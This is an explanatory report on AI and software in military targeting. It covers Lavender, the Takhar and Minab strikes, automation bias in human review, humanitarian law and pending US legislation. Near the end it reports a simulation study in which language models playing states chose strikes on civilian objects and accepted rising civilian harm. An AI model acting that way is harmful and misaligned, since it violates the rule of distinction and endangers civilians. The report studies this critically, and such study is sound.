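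The Israeli army rejects this account. Its spokesperson denied that a kill list exists and said the army does not use AI to incriminate people. The spokesperson also called the systems "auxiliary tools" and said an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the army told the Guardian that Lavender is a database, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* interprets the response as a claim that the software only organises intelligence and points out correlations.

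In a 2023 lecture, the army officer who led Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave an account closer to that of +972 Magazine's sources. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. The existence of a scoring system is therefore well supported. The figures of 37,000 and 10 percent, and the claim that officers adopted the lists automatically, depend on anonymous sources, although these sources had first-hand experience and several of them agreed.

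Ynet's *The first AI war?* summarises foreign reports that Israel also used Lavender in the 2026 war on Iran. Even if the 10 percent error rate was right for Gaza, it wouldn't show how often the system was wrong in Iran, where the population, the records and the people Israel was looking for were all different.

### The Takhar strike

On 2 September 2010, American aircraft attacked a car in a convoy in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan, and killed ten people. The military said it had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province. In *The Takhar attack* (2011), Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network concluded that the strike had instead killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had given up fighting in 2001 and was working on his nephew's election campaign. Clark interviewed survivors, witnesses, Afghan officials and senior officers of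 the special forces unit responsible.

The investigation had begun with information from a prisoner in American custody, which led the unit to identify one of the prisoner's relatives as Amin. The unit then mapped a group of insurgents from their phone calls. Amin had been calling a number in Kabul, and the analysts came to believe that its SIM card had been passed to him and that he had started calling himself Zabet Amanullah. emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) quotes this part of Clark's full report. By Clark's account, the number belonged to the real Amanullah, so the analysts had treated contact between two men as evidence that they were the same person.

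The analysts could have checked their theory against Amanullah's life. *The Takhar Case* (Clark, 2014) reports that he was famous in the province, was known to people at the presidential palace, and had appeared in the local media during the campaign. Amin later said in an interview that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone about two days before the strike. If that is true, a recording of the call would have contained both men's voices.

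On the day of the strike, the Office of the Secretary of Defense Public Affairs (2010) announced that it had followed "careful planning to ensure no civilians were present". Ten days later, a team of Afghan and NATO officials couldn't rule out civilian casualties, but its leader, Brigadier General Luigi Scollo, was "very confident" that the strike had killed Amin, according to ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010). Scollo wondered why an election official or candidate had been travelling with a known terrorist, when the team could have taken the same fact as a reason to doubt that the man was a terrorist.

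The strongest evidence against the military came in 2011, when Michael Semple, an expert on the Taliban then at Harvard, reported that he had interviewed Amin in Pakistan. In NPR's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011), Semple said that the man carried identification in Amin's name and matched essentially all the personal details the Americans had. A NATO spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel John Dorrian, replied that this was impossible and that "multiple sources of intelligence" confirmed the military had hit the right person, whom it had tracked for nearly six months. The US military said it had proof but could not publish it without exposing its methods.

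Secret evidence could prove the military right, but the public evidence strongly supports Clark. Tracking a phone for six months can show very accurately where it goes, but tracking it for longer does little to show who owns it. When Clark pressed the special forces officers about the real Amanullah, they said they had been targeting the telephones, not a name. The multiple sources could agree and still be wrong if they all relied on the belief that Amin had the SIM card.

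### What applies to language models

None of these three cases used a language model, but the same arithmetic applies to language models and any other system that selects people from a population. In Huyut's test on sanctions lists, the best model wrongly flagged 7 of 1,653 innocent customers who had an alert, or about 0.4 percent. If a model flagged civilians at that rate in the invented region of a million people, it would put about 4,200 of them on the list. Even if it also found 900 of the armed group's members, they would make up only 18 percent of the list. Deciding whether someone belongs to an armed group is usually harder than matching a name and a date of birth.

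The error rates of SKYNET and Lavender can't be applied to language models, because those rates depend on the particular program, threshold and population. A language model could do better or worse. It can use information that SKYNET's metadata left out. Given the slide on Zaidan, for example, a good model should take into account that a journalist who covers al-Qaeda has reason to contact its members. A model with access to local news could have found that Amanullah was a real person with a public career. But if the file already describes Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda, the model may repeat that.

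A language model's summary can also make one source look like several. It might present a call record, a location track and an analyst's note as three pieces of evidence against Amin, when all three depend on the assumption that he had the SIM card. Asking the model again, or having a different model read the same file, doesn't add a source. A second model might catch a mistake in the first one's reasoning, but neither can detect that the phone belongs to someone else if nothing in the file indicates it.

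Users can treat a model's stated confidence as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90 percent of the statements it makes with 90 percent confidence are true. A chatbot is not guaranteed to be calibrated. Shoker and Dorsey warn that language models can be confident but incorrect, and that developers rarely test for this where the consequences are most serious.

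A calibrated model can become badly wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose an agency tests a model on the files of 1,000 members and 1,000 civilians. It rates 450 of the members and 50 of the civilians as 90 percent likely to be members, so that rating is correct 90 percent of the time. If the model behaves the same way in the region, where only 1,000 of the one million people are members, it will give that rating to about 450 members and 49,950 civilians. Fewer than 1 percent of the people with that rating will be members.

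An agency can correct for this if it knows the real base rate, but the size of a clandestine group is often something it is trying to find out. It would also need to test the model on closed cases with the same kinds of records and gaps as the new ones, and repeat the test after changing the model or its instructions. Checking high confidence levels takes many cases. If a model assigned a probability of 99.9 percent in 300 cases and was right in all of them, its error rate on such cases would probably be below 1 percent, but it could still be nearly ten times the 0.1 percent that the model's confidence implies.

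## Does human review catch the errors?

Human review can reduce harm by removing civilians from a target list before an attack, so supporters of these systems rely heavily on it. However, a reviewer can approve a target without having a real chance of discovering that it is wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time to read the evidence as well as the summary. If a folder describes Abu Omar as a cell's financier based on a six-page interrogation report, a reviewer has to read the whole report to check that description.

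Reviewers need access to the original files, the grades the agency gave its sources, and a record of which files the software searched. Someone who sees only a model's summary can check whether it is coherent, but a coherent summary can still be false.

The original files may all share one mistake, so a reviewer also needs independent evidence. In the Takhar case, more phone records would only have repeated the mistake, while local news about the man carrying the phone could have exposed it.

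Finally, a reviewer must have the authority to reject a target. An analyst who has to prove that a target is civilian before anyone will remove it has much less power than one whose doubts suspend the attack until somebody resolves them. The rule for targets that nobody reviews in time also matters. A shortage of reviewers leads to unchecked attacks if those targets are attacked anyway, but only slows the campaign if they are held for review.

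### Fourteen minutes for each target

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war on Iran. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift without breaks, they would have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes to review 1,000 targets, or about 14 minutes per target with only one person reviewing each.

| Workload for the team of 20 | Minutes per target |
|---|---|
| 1,000 targets, one reviewer for each | 14.4 |
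| 1,000 targets, with three hours of each shift lost to breaks and handovers | 10.8 |
| 1,000 targets, with two people checking each one separately | 7.2 |
| 5,000 targets, one reviewer for each | 2.9 |
| 340 targets (the daily average in Iran over 38 days), one reviewer for each | 42.4 |

Project Maven says it has reached 5,000 in a single day, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

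Fourteen minutes may be enough to confirm from a recent picture that a known radar hasn't moved, but it is much less adequate for reviewing a file on a person. At the reading speed Anthropic assumed in its account-linking tests, a reviewer could read about 3,500 words in that time and would have no time left to look anything up.

Staff prepare many folders before a war and can take their time examining them, so the last check isn't the only one. But it is the only one that can catch changes since then.

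Errors also become harder to notice as they become rarer. Each member of the team sees 50 targets per shift. If 2 percent are wrong, that is one wrong target per shift on average, and if 0.5 percent are wrong, one every four shifts. After approving 199 correct targets, a reviewer may not look very hard at the next.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments with simulated drone strikes, participants briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again, unmarked, and had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian. After a robot agreed or disagreed, they made a final choice and decided whether to fire. The researchers had urged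 them not to kill innocent people by mistake and warned that the robot could be wrong.

The robot's advice was random. When the robot disagreed with participants, they changed their minds in most cases, and in about two-thirds of cases in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

The participants were students and online volunteers who had only a fading memory of a picture to rely on, so it was reasonable for them to defer to an adviser they thought competent. An analyst with the files open has more reason to trust their own judgment. The experiment is therefore most relevant to reviewers who see little more than the machine's conclusion.

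Reviewers who defer to software can miss errors they would have caught on their own. Kane and Chaudhry report that in tests by the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. If software got 40 objects out of 100 wrong, and a reviewer working alone would get 84 percent of those 40 right, the reviewer would correct about 34 of the mistakes by always trusting their own judgement. They would correct only about 11 if they deferred to the software in two-thirds of the disagreements.

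Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people's deference to AI varies with their knowledge of it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, with suggestions from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. These results are a good reason to test how well officers review after a short course on AI, but they can't show that the course makes officers worse at it, because the survey compared different members of the public and didn't train anyone.

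An experiment with doctors suggests that AI training doesn't prevent people from being misled by a language model's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by roughly 24 percentage points. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the experiment doesn't show whether its advice helps doctors on balance.

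Soldiers have also trusted machines too much in combat. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, so their operators learned to trust them. Kane and Chaudhry cite a later official inquiry that found the operators had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions no longer held. More time alone would not have helped them, because they had no other source to check.

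The shortest reported reviews in targeting were the 20-second checks of Lavender's output in Gaza. According to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man. That would reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. The invented team of 20 would have 43 times as long for each review.

The Israeli army disputes this account. If the officers described the practice correctly, a person approved every name but hardly reviewed any of them.

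### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most accounts describe two Tomahawks. The school had just announced it was closing because the war had started, and many parents hadn't arrived yet. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first missile, staff moved a group of pupils into the prayer room, and the second missile hit that area too.

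Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor's final count is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Early reports gave higher totals, from at least 165 in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) to 175 in Defense One. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many early reports called it a girls' school. In the prosecutor's count, 73 of the dead pupils were boys.

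A strike like this can result from stale data, from people failing to check the data, or from a model making a mistake with correct data. The evidence for each cause at Minab is very different.

The evidence for stale data is strong. The Defense Intelligence Agency's database still listed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. The fullest available account of how the site had changed is *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation in a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration. By 2017, walls and separate entrances apparently cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

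There is also considerable evidence that validation failed. Erfan writes that one analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. According to a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), nobody heeded the analyst's concerns and staff kept revalidating the school as a military target. Either the people validating the target lacked access to the analyst's warning, or they received it and the analyst lacked the authority to stop them.

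In July, CNN reported that military staff had ignored warnings about old data in the database, as Σγούρδου (2026) notes in HuffPost Greece. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the strike, according to Erfan. Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one.

The analyst's warning weakens Defense One's argument that targeting had become too fast for validation to keep up, because the military had more than six years to act on the warning. The pace of the first day probably removed a last chance to catch the mistake, but a slower pace alone would not have connected the two databases.

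No public evidence shows that a model made an error. A program that read the database perfectly would still have identified the building as military. Kane and Chaudhry concluded in August that the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete mistake by AI.

A month later, Bloomberg's investigation attributed a larger role to AI. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. According to Erfan's summary, Maven helped staff cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't flag the entry for Minab.

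If that is right, the staff relied on the software for a check it wasn't making. This is a failure of validation in which AI played a part, and it could have happened even if the software made no errors. It isn't publicly known whether a language model processed the entry. The headline about the Pentagon blaming AI is also overstated, because the findings come from unnamed officials and a Pentagon spokesperson said only that the matter was still under investigation.

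Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. The first claim may accurately describe its contract. But users can't tell from a list of 1,000 targets on a screen whether the software has checked the age of each entry, so somebody had to make sure they knew.

At a congressional hearing on 16 September, a few days before Bloomberg published its findings, witnesses warned more generally that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike is consistent with that warning, though the published account puts much of the blame on failures that began years before anyone used a language model for targeting.

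The full investigation could settle some of this, but the Pentagon has kept it secret. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. According to the television station KEYT, lawmakers say that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command then held on to it. In June, senators proposed withholding three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he released details of the strike (Bloomberg Government, *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike*, 2026).

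Bloomberg reported on 15 October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release the report before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). No public sign of it has appeared since.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray (reported in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). That fits with the database error, since people can deliberately aim at a building while being wrong about what it is. But the mission didn't accept the error as an excuse. It called the school "clearly identifiable" and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The State Department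 doesn't consider the UN report credible.

### What better tools could do

Software could have caught the mistake in Minab fairly easily, without deciding whether to attack anything. A program could compare the date of each database entry with the date of the latest image, look for a school on public maps, and search other systems for an analyst's objection.

Such tools can also direct reviewers to the folders that most need their time. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets in the invented case are wrong, and a program flags 80 percent of the wrong ones (16) and 10 percent of the correct ones (98). If the team spends an hour on each of these 114 targets, it still has about eight and a half minutes for each of the other 886, compared with 14 minutes for every target without the flags.

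That is an improvement, but four wrong targets are among the 886 that now get less attention. If staff assume that an unflagged target is correct, they will probably miss all four. The program should therefore list the checks it made and the date of the data it used, so that staff can tell whether a target was checked and no contradiction was found, or was never checked.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. The company says, in a description quoted by Erfan, that it is meant to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". This looks like the check some staff thought they already had. It would have helped at Minab only if it could access the analyst's note in the other system or recognise the playground in the pictures.

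Another kind of tool links each statement in an answer to its source, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it. The offline assistant that Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built stores the document title and page number with every passage. In a pilot, four image analysts from the Brazilian Air Force answered ten multiple-choice questions about radio waves and antennas, using the manual. They took 26.5 minutes on average, while the assistant got the same score, eight out of ten, in 7.1 minutes.

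The analysts worked without the assistant, so the pilot doesn't show whether people catch more errors when they have links to the sources. It also doesn't show that the analysts would catch the assistant's two mistakes, because they might have got the same two questions wrong.

Reviewers also can't use links to see what the software left out. The Brazilian assistant finds 20 passages and gives the model no more than five. A reviewer could open all five, find that they support the answer, and never see a sixth that contradicts it. When the claim is about a possible target, the software should search separately for evidence against it.

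According to the Pentagon, the AI assistant AskSage cut validation time by 97 percent in an Army exercise. The figure applies only to checking the civilian surroundings of a target, a much narrower job than establishing that the target is what the folder describes.

If the figure held in a war, it could make up for a lot of missing staff. The one civilian-harm specialist left at Central Command would have 43 seconds for each of 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift. With the assistant, the specialist could do in 43 seconds what would take 24 minutes without it. But the figure measures only time. To find out whether the assistant protects anyone, the Army would have to hide schools and clinics in the exercise and count how many of them people found with and without it. The result would also depend heavily on where the Army used the assistant, as Shoker and Dorsey point out.

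Most of the people who could use such a tool have gone. Besides the cuts at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, reductions of about 90 percent across the department left fewer than 20 people working on civilian harm, according to Erfan. These specialists provided independent review because their job was to look for civilians rather than produce targets. A targeting cell that runs the same software on its own list may be quicker, but it is less independent.

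### Which safeguards anyone has tested

| Safeguard | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Links from answers to source passages | Dantas and colleagues compared an assistant with four analysts, but not analysts using the assistant |
| Faster checks for civilians | The Pentagon reports a 97 percent saving of time in one exercise and gives no error rate |
| Maven's new check for inconsistent intelligence | Palantir has added it, without published results |
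| A Pentagon testing environment, evaluation team and AI oversight committee | Congress authorised all three, and the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for setting them up by August 2026 |
| Experiments on how carefully staff review targets at wartime speed | Kane and Chaudhry have proposed them |

The Pentagon has also lost some of the people who could do the testing. Hegseth cut the staff of its independent weapons-testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They add that the department relies on AI vendors to measure the performance of their own models.

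Those companies mostly test a model on its own, under calm and fixed conditions. Shoker and Dorsey argue that an armed force should instead test the model together with its data, its screens, the people using it and the speed they work at. Such a test would show whether analysts get worse at finding errors as they get used to the software.

Testers could measure how well human review catches errors by slipping folders from closed cases, some known to be wrong, into an ordinary day's work during an exercise. They would count how many of the wrong ones reviewers stopped when given 40 minutes per folder, then 14, then three. They would also have to count the correct targets that reviewers rejected, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

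## What law, military policy and company rules require

In a war, the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, determines whom a military may attack, whatever software proposed the target. A reviewer can check every fact in a folder and still approve an unlawful attack, because the facts, such as that someone talks to forty fighters, may not make that person a lawful target. The main targeting rules are in a 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have never ratified it, but both accept many of its targeting rules as customary law, which binds every state.

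### When a person is a lawful target

The basic rule of distinction allows forces to attack fighters and military objects but not civilians. A uniform or a personnel list usually shows who is a soldier in a regular army. Armed groups seldom have either, so an agency searching its files for their members has to establish each person's legal status as well as their identity.

The treaty requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. It doesn't specify how much doubt is enough, and there is no accepted percentage. Lavender's lists were reportedly right about 90 percent of the time. Lawyers might disagree about whether a 10 percent chance of killing a civilian counts as doubt, since some could argue that soldiers in battle rarely have more certainty than that. But the 90 percent was an average for a whole list, and an officer who read one man's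 file might have found out whether he was listed by mistake. The law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, so a 20-second check is hard to defend if they had time for a longer one.

Under international humanitarian law, civilians lose their protection from attack "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, published a widely cited interpretation of the phrase in 2009. Under that interpretation, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three tests. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, either by itself or as an integral part of a particular operation. The person must intend it to help one side against the other.

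For armed groups, the ICRC adds a category of people whose continuous job is to prepare, carry out or command such acts. Forces may attack them until they leave that role, even when asleep. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also do something that meets the three tests.

An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison. Some of +972 Magazine's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant whom Lavender marked early in the war in Gaza. The army says it assesses every strike individually. If the sources are right, the allowance would have made misidentification even more harmful, because an attack on the wrong man could also kill his neighbours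 and bring no military advantage.

### A pharmacist with forty contacts

Suppose an armed group has 40 fighters in a town, divided into four units of ten. Members of each unit all talk to one another but, for security, never to the other units. All 40 telephone the same pharmacist for medicine. She has 40 ties, while each fighter has ten. Of the 780 possible pairs of fighters, 600 are in different units and are connected only through her. Her betweenness is therefore 600, and every fighter's is zero.

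The record is complete and accurate. All of the pharmacist's contacts are fighters, and she ranks first by a wide margin. Attacking her would still be unlawful, because selling medicine is not taking part in hostilities. That would change only if she did something else that counted as taking part.

| What the pharmacist does | May a force attack her, under the ICRC's guidance? |
|---|---|
| Sells medicine to fighters and everyone else | No |
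| Also pays the group a monthly tax | No |
| Also recruits for the group, but has no part in its operations | No |
| Tells a unit where an army patrol is, so that the unit can ambush it | Yes, while she is doing it |
| Plans the units' attacks as a regular job | Yes, until she gives up that role |

The list of ties could be identical in all five cases. A language model that reads the messages has an advantage over a centrality score, since the messages may show whether she discusses antibiotics or patrols. But if the model's summary describes her as "a key link between the group's units", a reviewer couldn't use that description to decide whether the attack was lawful, because it would be true in all five cases.

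### Where states disagree

Britain ratified the treaty on the understanding that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. The Pentagon's law of war manual used to state that customary law contained no such presumption. In 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The revised rule is closer to the treaty but doesn't specify how strong the information must be.

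States also differ over who counts as a member of an armed group. The American manual includes people who do for the group what soldiers do for an army, which could cover a driver or a cook, while the ICRC would treat a cook as a civilian. If Abu Omar only pays the rent on a fighter's house, he is a civilian under the ICRC's guidance, but an American analyst might come across him while studying the group's finances, as the targeting manual recommends. The United States has bombed the Islamic State's cash stores and oil trucks on the theory that they sustained its war effort, which many other states reject. Although attacking a cash store is different from attacking a financier, a force that accepts the theory has more reason to collect files on financiers.

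In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court allowed the army to attack civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, including those who plan attacks or send others to carry them out. The army must have well-founded information and may not kill someone it could arrest without excessive risk. The court also required an independent investigation afterwards. A ranked list could start the search for such information, but it would not be enough to justify an attack under this ruling.

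### Outside armed conflict

Outside a war, human rights law applies, and it is much stricter than the law of war. Police may kill intentionally only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Membership of a group, however certain, is never enough to justify killing someone. Even if an agency has correctly identified a dangerous man, the police have to try to arrest him if he threatens nobody at that moment.

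Governments can gain more freedom to use lethal force by declaring that they are at war. Since September 2025 the American military has killed people on boats that it says were carrying drugs. The Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, but the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that the strikes violated human rights law. The same file on a suspected smuggler could support a missile strike under the administration's view but only an arrest under Türk's.

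Human rights law also protects privacy, liberty and free expression, so it is relevant to the surveillance of dissidents and petitioners even if nobody attacks them. The United States has long argued that its main human rights treaty obligations don't apply to what it does abroad, a position that UN bodies reject.

### What American policy covers

The Pentagon's main policy on software and lethal force is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last updated in 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires testing and legal review. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American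 policy, points out that "appropriate" leaves much room for interpretation.

A program that ranks suspects for an officer to consider isn't a weapon under this definition, so the directive doesn't apply to it. A model that chose targets aboard a drone would need special testing and review, but it could propose the same targets in an office without that scrutiny. The law of armed conflict would still apply to any resulting attack. The ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 cover all its AI, including decision support, but they are general aims, such as making systems traceable and reliable.

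The department's AI strategy of January 2026 emphasises speed. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it, he promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is meant for campaign planning, battle management and decision support. The military's legal advice is also under pressure. Shoker and Dorsey note that Hegseth has described safety and legal practices as "operational risks" and, during the war on Iran, ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers.

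At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst worried that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace nobody foresaw when writing the directive. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating".

Congress is considering two updates in the defence bill for 2027. The May draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would close the gap most directly. It would require the Pentagon to revise its policies, including the directive, to cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially influences" decisions about using force, and to set requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and auditing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes accompanying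 language that expressly includes target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research institute, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". William Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supported oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the controls as the technology improved.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version concentrates on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require that people be able to supervise and stop a system, and that records be kept of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. After a mistaken strike, investigators could use those records to see whether the error came from a database entry, a ranking formula or a model's summary. The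 bill would also set up a register of failures and near misses. It relies on the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The Senate text defines its scope less clearly than the House draft. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), much of which the committee adopted, applies to any autonomous weapon "or artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon operates. That could include a language model that reads files, although a model that only drafts a summary may seem too far removed from the use of force. Another Senate bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) is clearer because its list of high-consequence uses includes "intelligence support to lethal targeting".

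The Senate committee's version would also ban using this technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The ban would not protect people abroad.

By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Neither version was law at that point, and Congress often changes provisions when it merges the two chambers' bills.

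### The Red Cross and international talks

The ICRC wants new international rules on autonomous weapons, including a ban on those that target people. In a March 2026 position paper, it argued that the user of such a weapon may not know in advance whom it will strike, or exactly when and where. It thinks existing law applies but leaves some humanitarian, legal and ethical questions open.

The ICRC has not asked for a similar ban on decision-support software. It says the software may inform the judgments the law requires but must not replace them. A commander who adopts a target list without examining it would fail that standard, even if a person formally approved every name.

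Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. A group of government experts was due to complete its work before a treaty review conference in November 2026. The talks cover weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so even a strict agreement would not restrict most software that reads intelligence files.

General talks on military AI cover software used to help select targets, but they have produced no binding rules. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, fewer than half the countries present endorsed a declaration on responsible use, and the United States and China did not. A 2023 American declaration calls for human judgment, testing and accountability, but it is also voluntary.

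### Who answers for an error

Suppose a model merges the records of two men called Abu Omar, an analyst approves its summary, a commander orders a strike, and the wrong man dies. The analyst, the commander, the state and the company that supplied the model are arguably all responsible.

Military doctrine leaves the decision with the commander because the commander has the authority to refuse. But criminal liability usually requires more than a mistake. Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and a commander who received a well-documented folder that three offices had approved may have acted reasonably. The case is much stronger if the commander knew that the analysts had 20 seconds per name. Commanders can also be guilty of war crimes committed by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to act.

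The analyst was closer to the evidence and may have been careless. But blaming an analyst who had no access to the original reports, or no time to open them, would be unfair. Superiors who set a pace that left no time to open the reports would be blaming the analyst for their own decision.

International law makes the state responsible for what its armed forces do, without requiring proof of which individual was at fault. This rule suits errors caused by several small failures, and a state can pay compensation and change its procedures. The rule is hard to enforce because foreign victims can rarely sue a state in its own courts over a military operation, and the state often holds all the evidence in secret.

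Suppliers know most about how their models fail, and liability might make them test more carefully. But a company may not know that an army used its model on a particular file, and American courts often protect military contractors from lawsuits over combat. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the data in Maven. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. That reasonably describes who has authority, but it also shifts blame away from suppliers.

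Some philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where so many people and machines contribute to an act that nobody seems fully responsible for it. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), thinks Congress is responding to a fear that civilians will die "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain".

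The gap partly predates AI, because the law may hold no individual guilty if everyone makes an honest and reasonable mistake. Software can widen the gap by giving each person a reason to rely on somebody else's check. The analyst may assume that the program compared the dates, the commander that the analyst read the report, and the company that the army tested the program. In principle, state responsibility covers this situation best. For individuals, it is often fairest to ask who decided to use an untested system at that speed, because that person had time to think about it.

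According to Fudan University's analysis, investigators can't assign responsibility without records. They need to know what the model received and produced, which sources the reviewer opened and how long the review took, and a statement that a human was "in the loop" doesn't establish any of this.

### Do models choose lawful targets?

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall of the University of Oxford tested how language models behave when they choose targets themselves. In 90 simulated crises across three regions, the models played the countries involved and chose military actions over many turns. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, both from 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5, from 2025.

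All three models attacked civilian objects, and they broke the rule of distinction at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall also estimated how many civilians an attack on each target might kill. The average rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 late, so the models accepted more civilian harm as the fighting went on.

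These models are now well behind the best ones, so the figures can't be applied to current systems. Drinkall also tested ordinary commercial versions and doesn't claim to predict how a model adapted for an army would behave. The simulations involved strategy in a crisis, not identifying people from files. The difference between Llama and Gemini is probably the most useful result, because an armed force that switches suppliers may also change how readily its software proposes unlawful targets. The rise over time is a reason to test models in long exercises as well as with single questions.

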